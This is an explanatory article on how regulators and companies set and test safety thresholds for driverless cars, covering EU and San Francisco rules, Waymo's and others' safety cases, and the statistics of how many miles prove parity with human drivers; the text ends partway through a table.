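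The manufacturer must turn this into acceptance criteria, considering accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. According to a footnote, an aggregate criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death in 10 million hours) "could be considered" for bringing a system to market. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

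Converting it to a rate per mile means dividing by the average speed. At 30 mph, 10 million hours is 300 million miles, so the criterion is one death per 300 million miles, or about 3.3 per billion. The slower the vehicle, the more deaths per mile the criterion allows:

| Average speed | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|
| 10 mph | 10 |
| 20 mph | 5 |
| 30 mph | 3.3 |
| 60 mph | 1.7 |

A city taxi averaging 20 mph could match the British death rate of about 5 per billion miles and still meet the criterion, but the 2022 American rate of 13.5 would be too high at every speed in the table.

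The footnote gives no figure for injuries. Great Britain recorded about 83 casualties, including deaths, for every death in 2023. If the same ratio held for driverless cars, the 30 mph figure would correspond to about 280 casualties per billion miles, compared with the British average of 400. The ratio could easily differ, however, because driverless cars drive at different speeds and have different kinds of crash.

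The figure isn't binding, and a manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A new fleet also couldn't demonstrate the figure from its own record. Until March 2026 the EU's small-series scheme limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 new registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 75 million miles, and a fleet that exactly met the 30 mph criterion would have 0.25 expected deaths. The criterion is more useful as a design target that engineers can divide among possible failures.

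The regulation also sets concrete tests, and some of them demand much more than human ability. One concerns another vehicle cutting into the lane ahead. The *time to collision* is the gap between the two vehicles divided by their closing speed, so it is the time until they hit each other if neither changes speed. The driverless car must avoid the crash if the time to collision is at least

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

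where v is the closing speed, β is the maximum braking (6 metres per second squared for an ordinary car), ρ is the 0.1 seconds that the system takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, this gives 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The requirement holds only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

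No human driver starts braking within a tenth of a second, so a car can meet a standard of overall parity with human drivers and still have to outperform them in some situations. The regulation also requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at normal walking speed. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

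The approval authority inspects the manufacturer's safety argument, audits its management and runs its own tests. The manufacturer also needs a system for reporting how its vehicles perform in service. EU approval doesn't guarantee the right to operate, because each member state still regulates traffic and local transport services on its roads.

The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 and left the death criterion unchanged. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), prepares for lifting the 1,500 limit, starting with cars that park themselves. In a car park, these cars may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anything on or crossing their path. Regulators can more easily require this at such speeds because the car can almost always stop in time.

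### No threshold in American law

The United States has the largest driverless fleet in the Western world but no performance threshold. Federal safety standards mostly concern the vehicle, such as its brakes and lights, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) explains that a company can ask for an exemption if, say, its vehicle has no steering wheel. An exemption doesn't regulate the driving software. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but as of September 2025 it had set no minimum safety standard for automated driving systems.

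Federal proposals have mostly followed the safety-case approach. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case and safety management. Early in 2026 members of the House of Representatives proposed a new version of the SELF DRIVE Act. It would require developers to provide a safety case and would greatly raise the limit on exempted vehicles, now 2,500 a year per manufacturer. Neither proposal included a maximum injury rate.

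California's permits set no maximum rate either. The company itself states to the Department of Motor Vehicles that its vehicle is safe, and that statement covers only the operational design domain the company names. In June 2025, 30 companies could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three could deploy commercially. The department had no minimum safety performance standard for any of these permits, according to SFCTA, and it required no regular data from companies once they had deployed. The state's Public Utilities Commission adopted the broad goal of protecting passengers but declined to set performance targets for it.

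SFCTA also complained that companies had heavily redacted their 2025 reports to the commission. Waymo's filings for the third quarter of 2026 partly addressed this by including its statewide mileage and collisions, but a city still needs local figures to judge safety on its own streets.

### San Francisco's proposed staged permits

SFCTA has proposed the most detailed American scheme to use injury rates. Its framework has five stages, and a company has to earn each one:

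| Stage | Miles needed to enter | Cars per 250,000 residents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | 100 | No public passengers |
| Driverless pilot | 2 million with a safety driver | 50 | Evenings, quieter areas, up to 25 mph, no fares |
| Commercial 1 | 1 million driverless | 100 | Evenings, quieter areas, up to 25 mph |
| Commercial 2 | 2 million driverless | 500 | Midday and evenings, outside the urban core, up to 35 mph |
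| Commercial 3 | 5 million driverless | 1,000 | Any hour, up to 65 mph |

At every stage the fleet must stay below 75 injuries, 1.33 deaths and 132 damage-only collisions per 100 million miles (750, 13.3 and 1,320 per billion miles). These limits are the 2022 national rates for human drivers, and SFCTA calls them placeholders. It would prefer local rates, and it suggests that a regulator might instead use the rates of alert and attentive drivers.

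The framework also sets limits on events that may be signs of danger before anyone gets hurt, such as blocking a fire engine or stopping in traffic for more than two minutes. These limits tighten as the fleet grows. The limit on obstructing emergency crews, for example, falls from 7,000 incidents per 100 million miles in the pilot to 200 in the last stage. SFCTA keeps the injury limit constant because it considers a worse-than-human rate unacceptable at any stage.

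After only 1 million miles, the injury limit distinguishes poorly between safe and dangerous fleets. A fleet that has injured one person by then has a rate of 100 per 100 million miles and fails, so only a fleet that has injured nobody can pass. If injuries occur independently, a fleet whose true rate equals the human average of 0.75 injuries per million miles has a 47% chance of passing (e^(−0.75)). A fleet with twice the human rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 93% chance.

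The limit on deaths is even stricter, because after a single death a fleet needs to drive about 75 million miles to bring its rate back below 1.33 per 100 million miles. Only the largest fleets could drive that far in a reasonable time. SFCTA leaves the regulator some discretion, so a death the company isn't responsible for needn't end its service.

The placeholder figures have faults too. SFCTA says its death rate of 1.33 leaves out drunk drivers, but that figure almost matches the 2022 rate for all American drivers. Drunk-driving crashes cause about three in ten American road deaths, so leaving them out would give a rate closer to 0.9. The national rates also don't count vehicles involved in crashes, so a fleet as safe as human drivers could look up to twice as dangerous.

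SFCTA tested the framework on an imaginary company, Omicron, using simulated data. In its first three months without drivers, Omicron covered about 309,000 miles and had one damage-only collision, a rate of 324 per 100 million miles. The company therefore went onto provisional status and had to show a falling rate each quarter. It added miles without another such collision, and its rate dropped below the limit in May 2024. After about 1.3 million driverless miles, it moved up a stage. The simulation shows that the procedure works administratively, but not that companies passing it would be safe, because SFCTA chose the crash rates.

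SFCTA acknowledges this limitation. Its experts distinguished between proving statistically that a fleet is safe and managing the risk to the public while evidence accumulates, and the framework is mainly for managing that risk. The fleet limits are therefore at least as important as the injury limits, because fifty slow cars on quiet evening streets can do only limited harm, even if they turn out to drive worse than people.

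### How Waymo decides that its cars are ready

The United States has no official threshold, so each developer decides when its system is safe enough. Waymo described its method in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020). The company examines the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the service by analysing hazards, running simulations, testing on closed courses and driving on public roads with trained staff behind the wheel. Before it enters a new area or new conditions, it reviews all the results together, relying on engineering judgement rather than any single number, and goes ahead if it finds no unreasonable risk.

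One of the two main ways developers use the human comparison is to judge a forecast of how often their cars would crash. When a trained driver takes over during testing, Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover. In 2020 it published its record from 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, which listed 18 real collisions and 29 simulated ones. Together they give an estimate of how often the cars would crash with nobody at the wheel, which Waymo can compare with a human rate. The estimate depends on how well the simulation predicts what other drivers would have done.

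Waymo also tests its software against a model of an unusually good driver, who is unimpaired and always watching the road. In 2022 its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how the model driver and the software would have responded to another road user's mistake. The model driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while the software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver and resembles the British idea of a careful and competent driver. But it covers only situations that someone chose to reconstruct, so it can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

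Later papers describe the same approach as a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) sets out the structure of the argument, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) lists criteria for approving each new software release. The criteria include predicted collision risk, cybersecurity, obeying the rules of the road, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and obstructing traffic. A release with an excellent predicted injury rate could therefore still fail because it blocks junctions.

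Outsiders can learn from these papers what Waymo measures but not what scores it requires, and Waymo makes the final decision itself. For this reason, European approval and the proposed federal programme add an outside examiner.

### Tesla's billions of miles and Aurora's safety case

People often mistake Tesla's much larger mileage figures for safety thresholds. In his 2016 *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that worldwide regulatory approval would require about 6 billion miles, but none of the rules above contains such a requirement. Tesla's cars were then collecting just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching that total would have taken about five and a half years. The plan also aimed for cars ten times safer than manual driving.

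In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has so many rare situations. The figure measures training data rather than injuries. A developer could train on 10 billion miles and still have a dangerous car, and Waymo reached a low injury rate with far less data. Tesla didn't treat the figure as a strict condition. Later that month, before its customers had reached 10 billion miles, it began offering some rides in Austin without a safety monitor.

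Both totals consist overwhelmingly of miles that customers drove while supervising a driver-assistance system. These drivers prevent some crashes that the software would otherwise cause, so even 10 billion such miles wouldn't establish the injury rate of a driverless Tesla. The miles could show how often drivers intervene, and a company could simulate what would have happened without those interventions, as Waymo does.

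Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, relied on a safety case from the start. Its framework divides the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads into five parts. The vehicles must drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously and withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company must be trustworthy. In spring 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, and began hauling freight there with nobody at the wheel.

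Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for one, citing prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't needed for safety. The completed safety case had been enough for Aurora and for Texas, but not for PACCAR.

### Before launch and after it

A company that hasn't launched has no driverless miles, so regulators can't base its first approval on a measured injury rate. Before launch, a threshold can only be applied to a forecast. The forecast may combine simulated crashes, track tests and supervised driving, and each involves assumptions that may prove wrong once driverless service begins.

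An authority can approve driverless cars in stages. It has no measured injury rate when it decides whether to allow the first 50 cars, but the record of those 50 can help it decide whether to allow 500. The public still bears some risk while the fleet builds this record, so the size of each stage should depend on how much harm the authority is willing to accept if the safety forecast is wrong.

Regulators need a different kind of rule for monitoring after launch, because they have to decide what would make them act. The British, EU and UN rules all require companies or governments to keep monitoring the cars, but none sets an injury rate at which a fleet must stop. California's experience suggests that something other than a rate may prompt action. The state suspended Cruise after one crash, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented what happened. It did not wait for the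 additional injuries needed to establish a statistically convincing rate.

Monitoring also has to account for software updates. A developer may release several versions a year, so a fleet's record over the past 100 million miles can include versions no longer in use. A regulator can pool the miles from all versions if it believes each version is at least as safe as the last. But an update could improve the car's average driving and make it worse at something rare, such as reading a police officer's hand signals. The old miles would then make the new version look safer than it is.

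## How many miles it takes to show parity

Crashes that injure people are rare per mile, and fatal crashes are much rarer. A fleet can therefore drive a long way without hurting anyone even if it is no safer than human drivers. The number of miles needed to show that it is at least as safe depends mostly on how rare the event is and how much safer the fleet really is.

### A fleet with a clean record

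Suppose a fleet has a certain kind of crash at a constant rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving one mile without such a crash is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). At one crash per million miles, for example, the fleet has a 37% chance of driving 1 million miles without a crash and a 5% chance of driving 3 million without one.

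The standard test starts by assuming that the fleet is no safer than human drivers. The authority works out how likely such a fleet would be to have a record this clean, and rejects the assumption if the chance is 5% or less. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so the fleet needs about

n = 3/r

miles without a crash, where r is the human rate. Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American rates for 2013. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, it needs 3.9 million miles without an injury.

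Statisticians call this result 95% confidence, meaning that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the fleet has a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers. The 95% level is a convention. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the figure for deaths to 64 million miles. Requiring 99% would raise it to 422 million miles.

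A fleet that has had a crash can still pass, but it needs more miles. Under the *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible number of rare, independent events, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

| Events so far | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 6.2 million |
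| 2 | 578 million | 8.2 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 10.1 million |

The authority should choose the mileage in advance. If a company can keep driving and request a decision whenever its record looks good, a fleet no safer than human drivers has more than a 5% chance of eventually passing.

### RAND's billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive before anyone can estimate its death or injury rate to within 20%. If a fleet has had x events, chance alone could easily have moved that count by 1.96√x in either direction, which is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. That share falls to 0.2 when x is 96. A fleet that matched the human rates would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths and 125 million miles to have 96 reported injuries.

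The RAND report also calculates that a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers must drive 11 billion miles to show that it is safer on deaths, and 161 million miles on reported injuries. Other publications often give 5 billion miles for deaths, including *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper for SAE International. That figure is also in the RAND report, but a fleet that is 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of passing the test after 5 billion miles, compared with 80% after 11 billion.

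Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into time by imagining 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The cars would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so 275 million miles would take 12.5 years and 11 billion miles would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes.

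In an online discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the calculation silly because it assumed only 100 cars. He noted that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, not whether cars already in mass operation have proved safe. He compared this decision with certifying an airliner. Regulators can see that most large airliners have had few accidents, but they have to decide about a new type before it has a record.

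Waymo has taken an approach between the two by expanding gradually. Its vehicles drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, more than RAND's hypothetical fleet would drive in a year.

### When both fleets have crashes

A real fleet will have some crashes, so the authority needs a way to compare two rates that are both above zero. Suppose the human rate is r₀ and the fleet's true rate, r₁, is lower.

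A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have r₀n crashes in n miles on average. The actual count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(r₀n), and it falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average only 5% of the time. The authority therefore passes a fleet if its count is below

r₀n − 1.645√(r₀n)

A safer fleet can still fail through bad luck. It has r₁n crashes on average, and 80% of the time its count stays below r₁n + 0.84√(r₁n). For the fleet to have an 80% chance of passing, this number must be no higher than the pass mark. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

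n = [1.645√r₀ + 0.84√r₁]² / (r₀ − r₁)²

The 80% is the *power* of the test, the chance that it will show a safer fleet to be safer. A high confidence level limits the public's risk from the approval of a fleet that is no safer than human drivers. Power matters to both the company and the public, because a test that misses a real improvement keeps a safer fleet off the road.

Kalra and Paddock used a slightly simpler formula, with the fleet's rate r₁ in both terms of the numerator. For their example of a 20% reduction in deaths, it gives 11 billion miles, while the formula above gives 13 billion.

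Teoh and colleagues provide human rates that suit a city taxi service better than the national averages. In the urban areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, leaving out freeways, human drivers had 1.49 injury crash involvements and 0.022 fatal ones per million miles. If a fleet has 80% fewer injury involvements, its rate is 0.298 per million miles. The numerator is then (1.645 × 1.221 + 0.84 × 0.546)² = 6.08 and the denominator is 1.192² = 1.42, so the fleet needs 4.3 million miles. For other reductions the formula gives:

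| True reduction | Miles needed, injury involvements | Miles needed, fatal involvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 million | 27 billion |
| 20% | 96 million | 6.5 billion |
| 50% | 13 million | 910 million |
| 80% | 4.3 million | 290 million |
| 90% | 3.0 million | 205 million |

The required mileage is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the improvement from 20% to 10% roughly quadruples the mileage. An authority would have needed 400 million miles of city driving, for injuries alone, to prove on the road the 10% improvement in Kalra and Groves's early-release policy. That is more than Waymo has driven so far.

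A fleet that only matches human drivers cannot pass this test, however far it drives. Kalra and Paddock noted that an authority could ask an easier question, whether the fleet is worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. If the margin is 20% and the fleet's true rate equals the human one, the same reasoning gives 117 million miles for injury involvements and 7.9 billion for fatal ones. So even with a generous margin, fleets cannot show parity on deaths until they are much larger.

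The formula is crude when crashes are few because it approximates their number with a bell curve. This works well in the 20% row, where human drivers would have about 144 involvements over the distances listed. In the 80% row they would have only 6.4, and the formula implies a pass mark of 2.2, but a fleet can only have a whole number of crashes. The exact Poisson calculation allows two, and requires 286 million miles for deaths instead of 290 million. The errors grow as the fleet gets safer. For a 90% reduction in deaths, the exact calculation requires 216 million miles, 11 million more than in the table.

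The formula also treats the human rate as exactly known. Chance hardly affects the human figures, because they come from 222 billion miles of driving and include 4,895 fatal involvements. Waymo illustrates this with one of its own comparisons, which counts 34 airbag-deployment crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles. The confidence interval's width hardly changes once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller driverless fleet. More driving would not remove mistakes in how police record human crashes.

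### What Waymo's mileage shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo car in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. At the human rate of 0.022 fatal involvements per million miles, a fleet would expect 50 × 0.022 = 1.1 over that distance and would have an e^(−1.1), or 33%, chance of having none. The 95% upper confidence bound on the driverless cars' rate is 3/50 = 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

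By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a significant finding on deaths, and it publishes fatal crashes only in a combined count with crashes that caused serious injuries. Its figures imply three crashes in that combined count, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's count excludes any crash for which it couldn't obtain a police report.

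At most three of the counted crashes can have been fatal, and what the record shows depends on how many were:

| Fatal involvements in 271 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate | Highest rate compatible with the record, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.30 |

With no fatal crashes or one, Waymo would have passed a 95% test of whether it is less deadly than human drivers. With two or three, a fleet as deadly as human drivers could have had the same record by luck. These numbers are approximate because the human rate comes from four urban areas up to 2024, and Waymo has since added Atlanta. Fatal crashes count no matter who caused them, so a speeding driver who hits a stationary Waymo car and dies adds one to the total.

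The three crashes against 58 show that Waymo's cars are in far fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. But only about six of the 58 would have been fatal, so the combined result could hold even if the cars were no better than people at avoiding deaths. Showing an 80% reduction in fatal crash involvements takes 290 million miles, and Waymo had driven more than that by the end of September. If the true reduction is that large, Waymo's record of fatal crashes should soon be enough to show it.

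### Constant rates, independent crashes and unchanged software

All these calculations assume that the fleet has one constant crash rate. Night driving can be more dangerous than day driving, as long as its share of the fleet's miles stays the same. Suppose a fleet has 0.2 injury crashes per million miles by day and 1.0 by night. If it drives a tenth of its miles at night, its overall rate is 0.28. If the company extends evening service until two-fifths of the miles are at night, the rate rises to 0.52 with no change in the cars. A fleet's record therefore predicts its future crash rate only while it keeps driving the same mix of roads and hours.

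The formulas also assume that one crash doesn't make another more likely. This assumption is weaker for software than for people, because every car in the fleet runs the same program. If a mapping error sends cars the wrong way through a junction, several may crash there before anyone corrects it. If crashes always came in pairs, the pairs would occur at half the rate of the crashes, so a fleet would need 6/r clean miles instead of 3/r, and the 275 million miles for deaths would become 550 million. Counting injured people also breaks the assumption, because one collision can injure several people. Counting the vehicles involved largely avoids the problem with injury counts.

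Software updates can also change the injury rate, and Kalra and Paddock warned that they might require still more miles of testing. An authority could restart the count after each release, and a large fleet drives enough miles to make this practical for injuries. Waymo drives about 2.6 million miles a week in California, so it would need less than two weeks to cover the 4.3 million miles that would show an 80% reduction. A seriously bad update would show up about as quickly. If a release raised the injury rate from 0.3 per million miles to the human rate of 1.49, five million miles would bring seven or eight injury crashes instead of one or two.

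Restarting the count after each software release doesn't work for deaths. A release that raised the fatal rate from a fifth of the human rate to the full human rate would be expected to cause 0.11 fatal involvements over the same five million miles, instead of 0.02. The increase would not be detectable until the fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles on that release.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group, that most of the total comes from recent software because the fleet has grown so fast, and that researchers commonly pool different manufacturers' automatic brakes to measure the technology's overall effect. A pooled record shows how many injuries the service has caused, but it is much weaker evidence about the release now on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide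 to writing safety cases, advises some road testing for every version.

Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system in an unchanging environment is normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful because it describes the best case. If a company's miles are too few to support its claim even when every mile counts in full, they are also too few when some come from old software.

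### Starting from what is already known

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Before a company takes the driver out, it also has other reasons to think its car is safe, such as simulations, track tests and checks on the emergency-stop system. *Bayesian inference* can combine that knowledge with the road record. An assessor states how probable a claim is before seeing the record (the *prior* probability), then revises that probability as the miles accumulate. The result is the kind of statement people usually want, such as a 95% probability that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one.

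When a fleet has few or no deaths, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who picks a mathematically convenient curve may build in optimism without noticing. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor only to state a prior confidence that the car has met a given safety goal. Many priors fit that statement, and their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, always uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

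In their example, a company aims for a car a hundred times safer than the human average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before road testing, it is 90% confident that it has succeeded. The most pessimistic prior that fits this has only two possibilities: the car just meets its goal, or it is very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1 and must rise to 19 to 1 to reach 95% probability.

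Each mile without a death favours the safe car a little. After n such miles the odds have grown by a factor of e^((r₀ − g)n), where g is the rate the company is aiming for. The odds need to grow by 19/9, or 2.11, and so

n = ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.0109 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles

which is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With less initial confidence the car has to drive much further:

| Confidence before driving that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% probability |
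|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with even odds of parity needs almost the same mileage as RAND's estimate, while one who starts 95% confident of it needs none. If a company starts at 90% and a critic at 10%, the fleet must drive 476 million miles to settle their disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on experience, as the fraction of similar systems passing the same checks that turned out to be safe. That works for the nuclear protection systems on which engineers developed the method, because the industry has built many of them and records their failures. Very few driverless systems have a long record, so 90% confidence would be largely the company's own judgement, and the company has a reason to be generous. Strigini concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily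 on prior confidence. A company using the method must at least state its confidence and defend it.

A single death also raises the formula's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the ordinary calculation. The assessor said only that the car was probably at least as safe as its goal, so it could be almost perfect. An almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so under the most pessimistic prior one death counts very strongly against the car. An assessor who could justify saying more about the car's likely death rate would get a less extreme answer.

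The same approach can give an update partial credit for the miles its predecessor drove. Suppose the old version has just driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

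With 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs more miles than the old one did, even though it seems to start with an advantage. The old version had strong evidence that it met the goal, while the new one has only the claim that it is probably no worse. A longer record for the old version can eventually increase the miles the new one needs. If the old car looks almost perfect, a worse successor becomes a serious possibility, and only the successor's own miles can rule it out. The same arithmetic applies when a company takes unchanged cars to a new city and is 80% or 99% confident that the streets are no more dangerous.

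*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for starting a service without first driving hundreds of millions of miles. At the start, an authority estimates how likely the cars are to get through the next limited stretch of driving without a serious failure, rather than whether they will be safe over their whole lifetime, and sets the size of the fleet accordingly. Each safe stretch then justifies a longer one.

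### Minor crashes, near misses and simulation

Researchers can also get around the mileage problem by using *surrogate* evidence, which means counting something more common than the harm itself. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers have 68 injury involvements for each fatal one, so an authority learns about injuries 68 times faster than about deaths. Dividing Waymo's 14 injury involvements in 50 million miles by 68 would suggest 0.2 fatal ones, compared with 1.1 for human drivers.

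That estimate is valid only if driverless cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers, and Waymo's record shows that such ratios can differ a lot. Its figures up to June 2026 imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. About one in 18 of the human drivers' injury crashes involved a serious injury or death. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 would have been serious, but three were, so the injury count overpredicted serious crashes in this case.

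An estimate of deaths based on minor crashes could as easily be too optimistic. A fleet that almost never bumps into the car ahead but, on rare occasions, fails to recognise a person lying in the road would have an excellent record on minor crashes and a poor one on deaths. Minor crashes predict deaths only if the same failures cause both. The ratio of minor crashes to deaths must also stay the same from one software version to the next, and someone has to check it against enough real deaths and serious injuries to measure it.

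Near misses are more common still, but harder to interpret. A human driver who comes within a second of a collision is in great danger, because people take most of a second or more to start braking. A car that starts braking within a tenth of a second has more time to spare, so an authority that used the human ratio of near misses to crashes would overestimate its risk. The human ratio could also lead to an underestimate, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist won't record a near miss unless somebody reviews the sensor data afterwards.

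During testing, developers also count *disengagements*, when the automation stops driving and a human takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the models useful for planning tests, but they advise against using the trend as evidence of safety. As the car improves, the person behind the wheel may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because the human is missing dangers. A company could also meet a disengagement target by telling its drivers to intervene less.

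*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) explains how Waymo simulated the outcomes of disengagements during 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. For each one, Waymo ran the same software version from the moment the driver took over and checked whether the simulated car would have touched anything. If its path crossed another road user's, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved in response. The simulated car made no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements.

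Of the 47 real and simulated contacts, 30 were the mildest kind. Eight were serious enough to deploy an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those were simulated. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. The simulated contacts depend on the model of human reactions, which gave each person a single fixed response. Real drivers' reactions vary, and a slightly slower one can turn a near miss into a collision.

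Waymo's later record gives a rough check on the forecast of eight airbag crashes in 6.1 million miles, or 1.3 per million. Its driverless cars in the Phoenix area have since had 0.30 per million over 92 million miles, so the forecast was more than four times too high, at least as a prediction of the later service. The simulations used the 2019 software, and Waymo improved its cars using what it learned from those disengagements, so the gap may reflect better driving, simulations that overestimated crashes, or both.

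Surrogate data also have to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can let the car continue or make it brake. It makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, braking needlessly twice and missing a real danger twice. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish the needless braking, which annoys passengers, from the missed dangers, which could kill someone. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such coarse data can make unreliable software look reliable enough.

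## Building a fair human benchmark

The human injury rates that researchers compare with driverless fleets differ by a factor of nearly five, although they all describe American roads. Kalra and Paddock's national rate is 770 injured people per billion miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated 1,490 vehicles in injury crashes per billion miles for the areas where Waymo operated. In September, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 of the approximately 1,024 injury crashes that human drivers would have had over 271.3 million miles. This implies a human rate of 3,770 per billion miles, which matches the rate on Waymo's safety page.

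A fleet with 1,000 injury crashes per billion miles would look more dangerous than human drivers when compared with the lowest of these figures, and nearly four times safer when compared with the highest.

### Why the human figures differ

Waymo's figure uses the method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023) by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo. They combined police crash records with official mileage for 2022 to calculate crash rates for the whole country and for three counties where driverless taxis run.

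| Source | What it counts | Where and when | Per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock | People with reported injuries | All US roads, 2013 | 770 |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes | US roads except freeways, 2022 | 1,210 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Vehicles in police-reported injury crashes | Four urban areas except freeways, 2021–2024 | 1,490 |
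| Scanlon and colleagues | Passenger vehicles in injury crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | US roads except freeways, 2022 | 1,760 |
| Waymo | The same | Waymo's five areas except freeways | 3,770 |

Waymo's figure is much higher than Teoh and colleagues' mainly because it adds unreported injury crashes, which raises the rate by nearly half, and because of San Francisco, which accounts for most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland, and got 1,270 per billion miles. Scanlon and colleagues used San Francisco County alone and got 3,980 before any correction. Waymo's current figure for San Francisco is 6,710. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the 1,024 crashes that human drivers would have had.

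Despite their different benchmarks, the two comparisons show almost the same reduction in injury crashes for Waymo, 81% and 82%. Each team counted Waymo's crashes to match its human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues left out crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, and found 280 injury crashes per billion miles. Waymo counts every alleged injury and gets 670. Mixing the two methods would give misleading results. Comparing Waymo's 670 with Teoh's human benchmark of 1,490 would show a reduction of only 55%, while comparing Teoh's 280 with Waymo's human benchmark of 3,770 would show 93%.

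Several separate choices go into a human figure, and Scanlon and colleagues measured the size of most of them:

| Change to the human figure | Measured on | Effect on the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes | Police-reported crashes | +78% |
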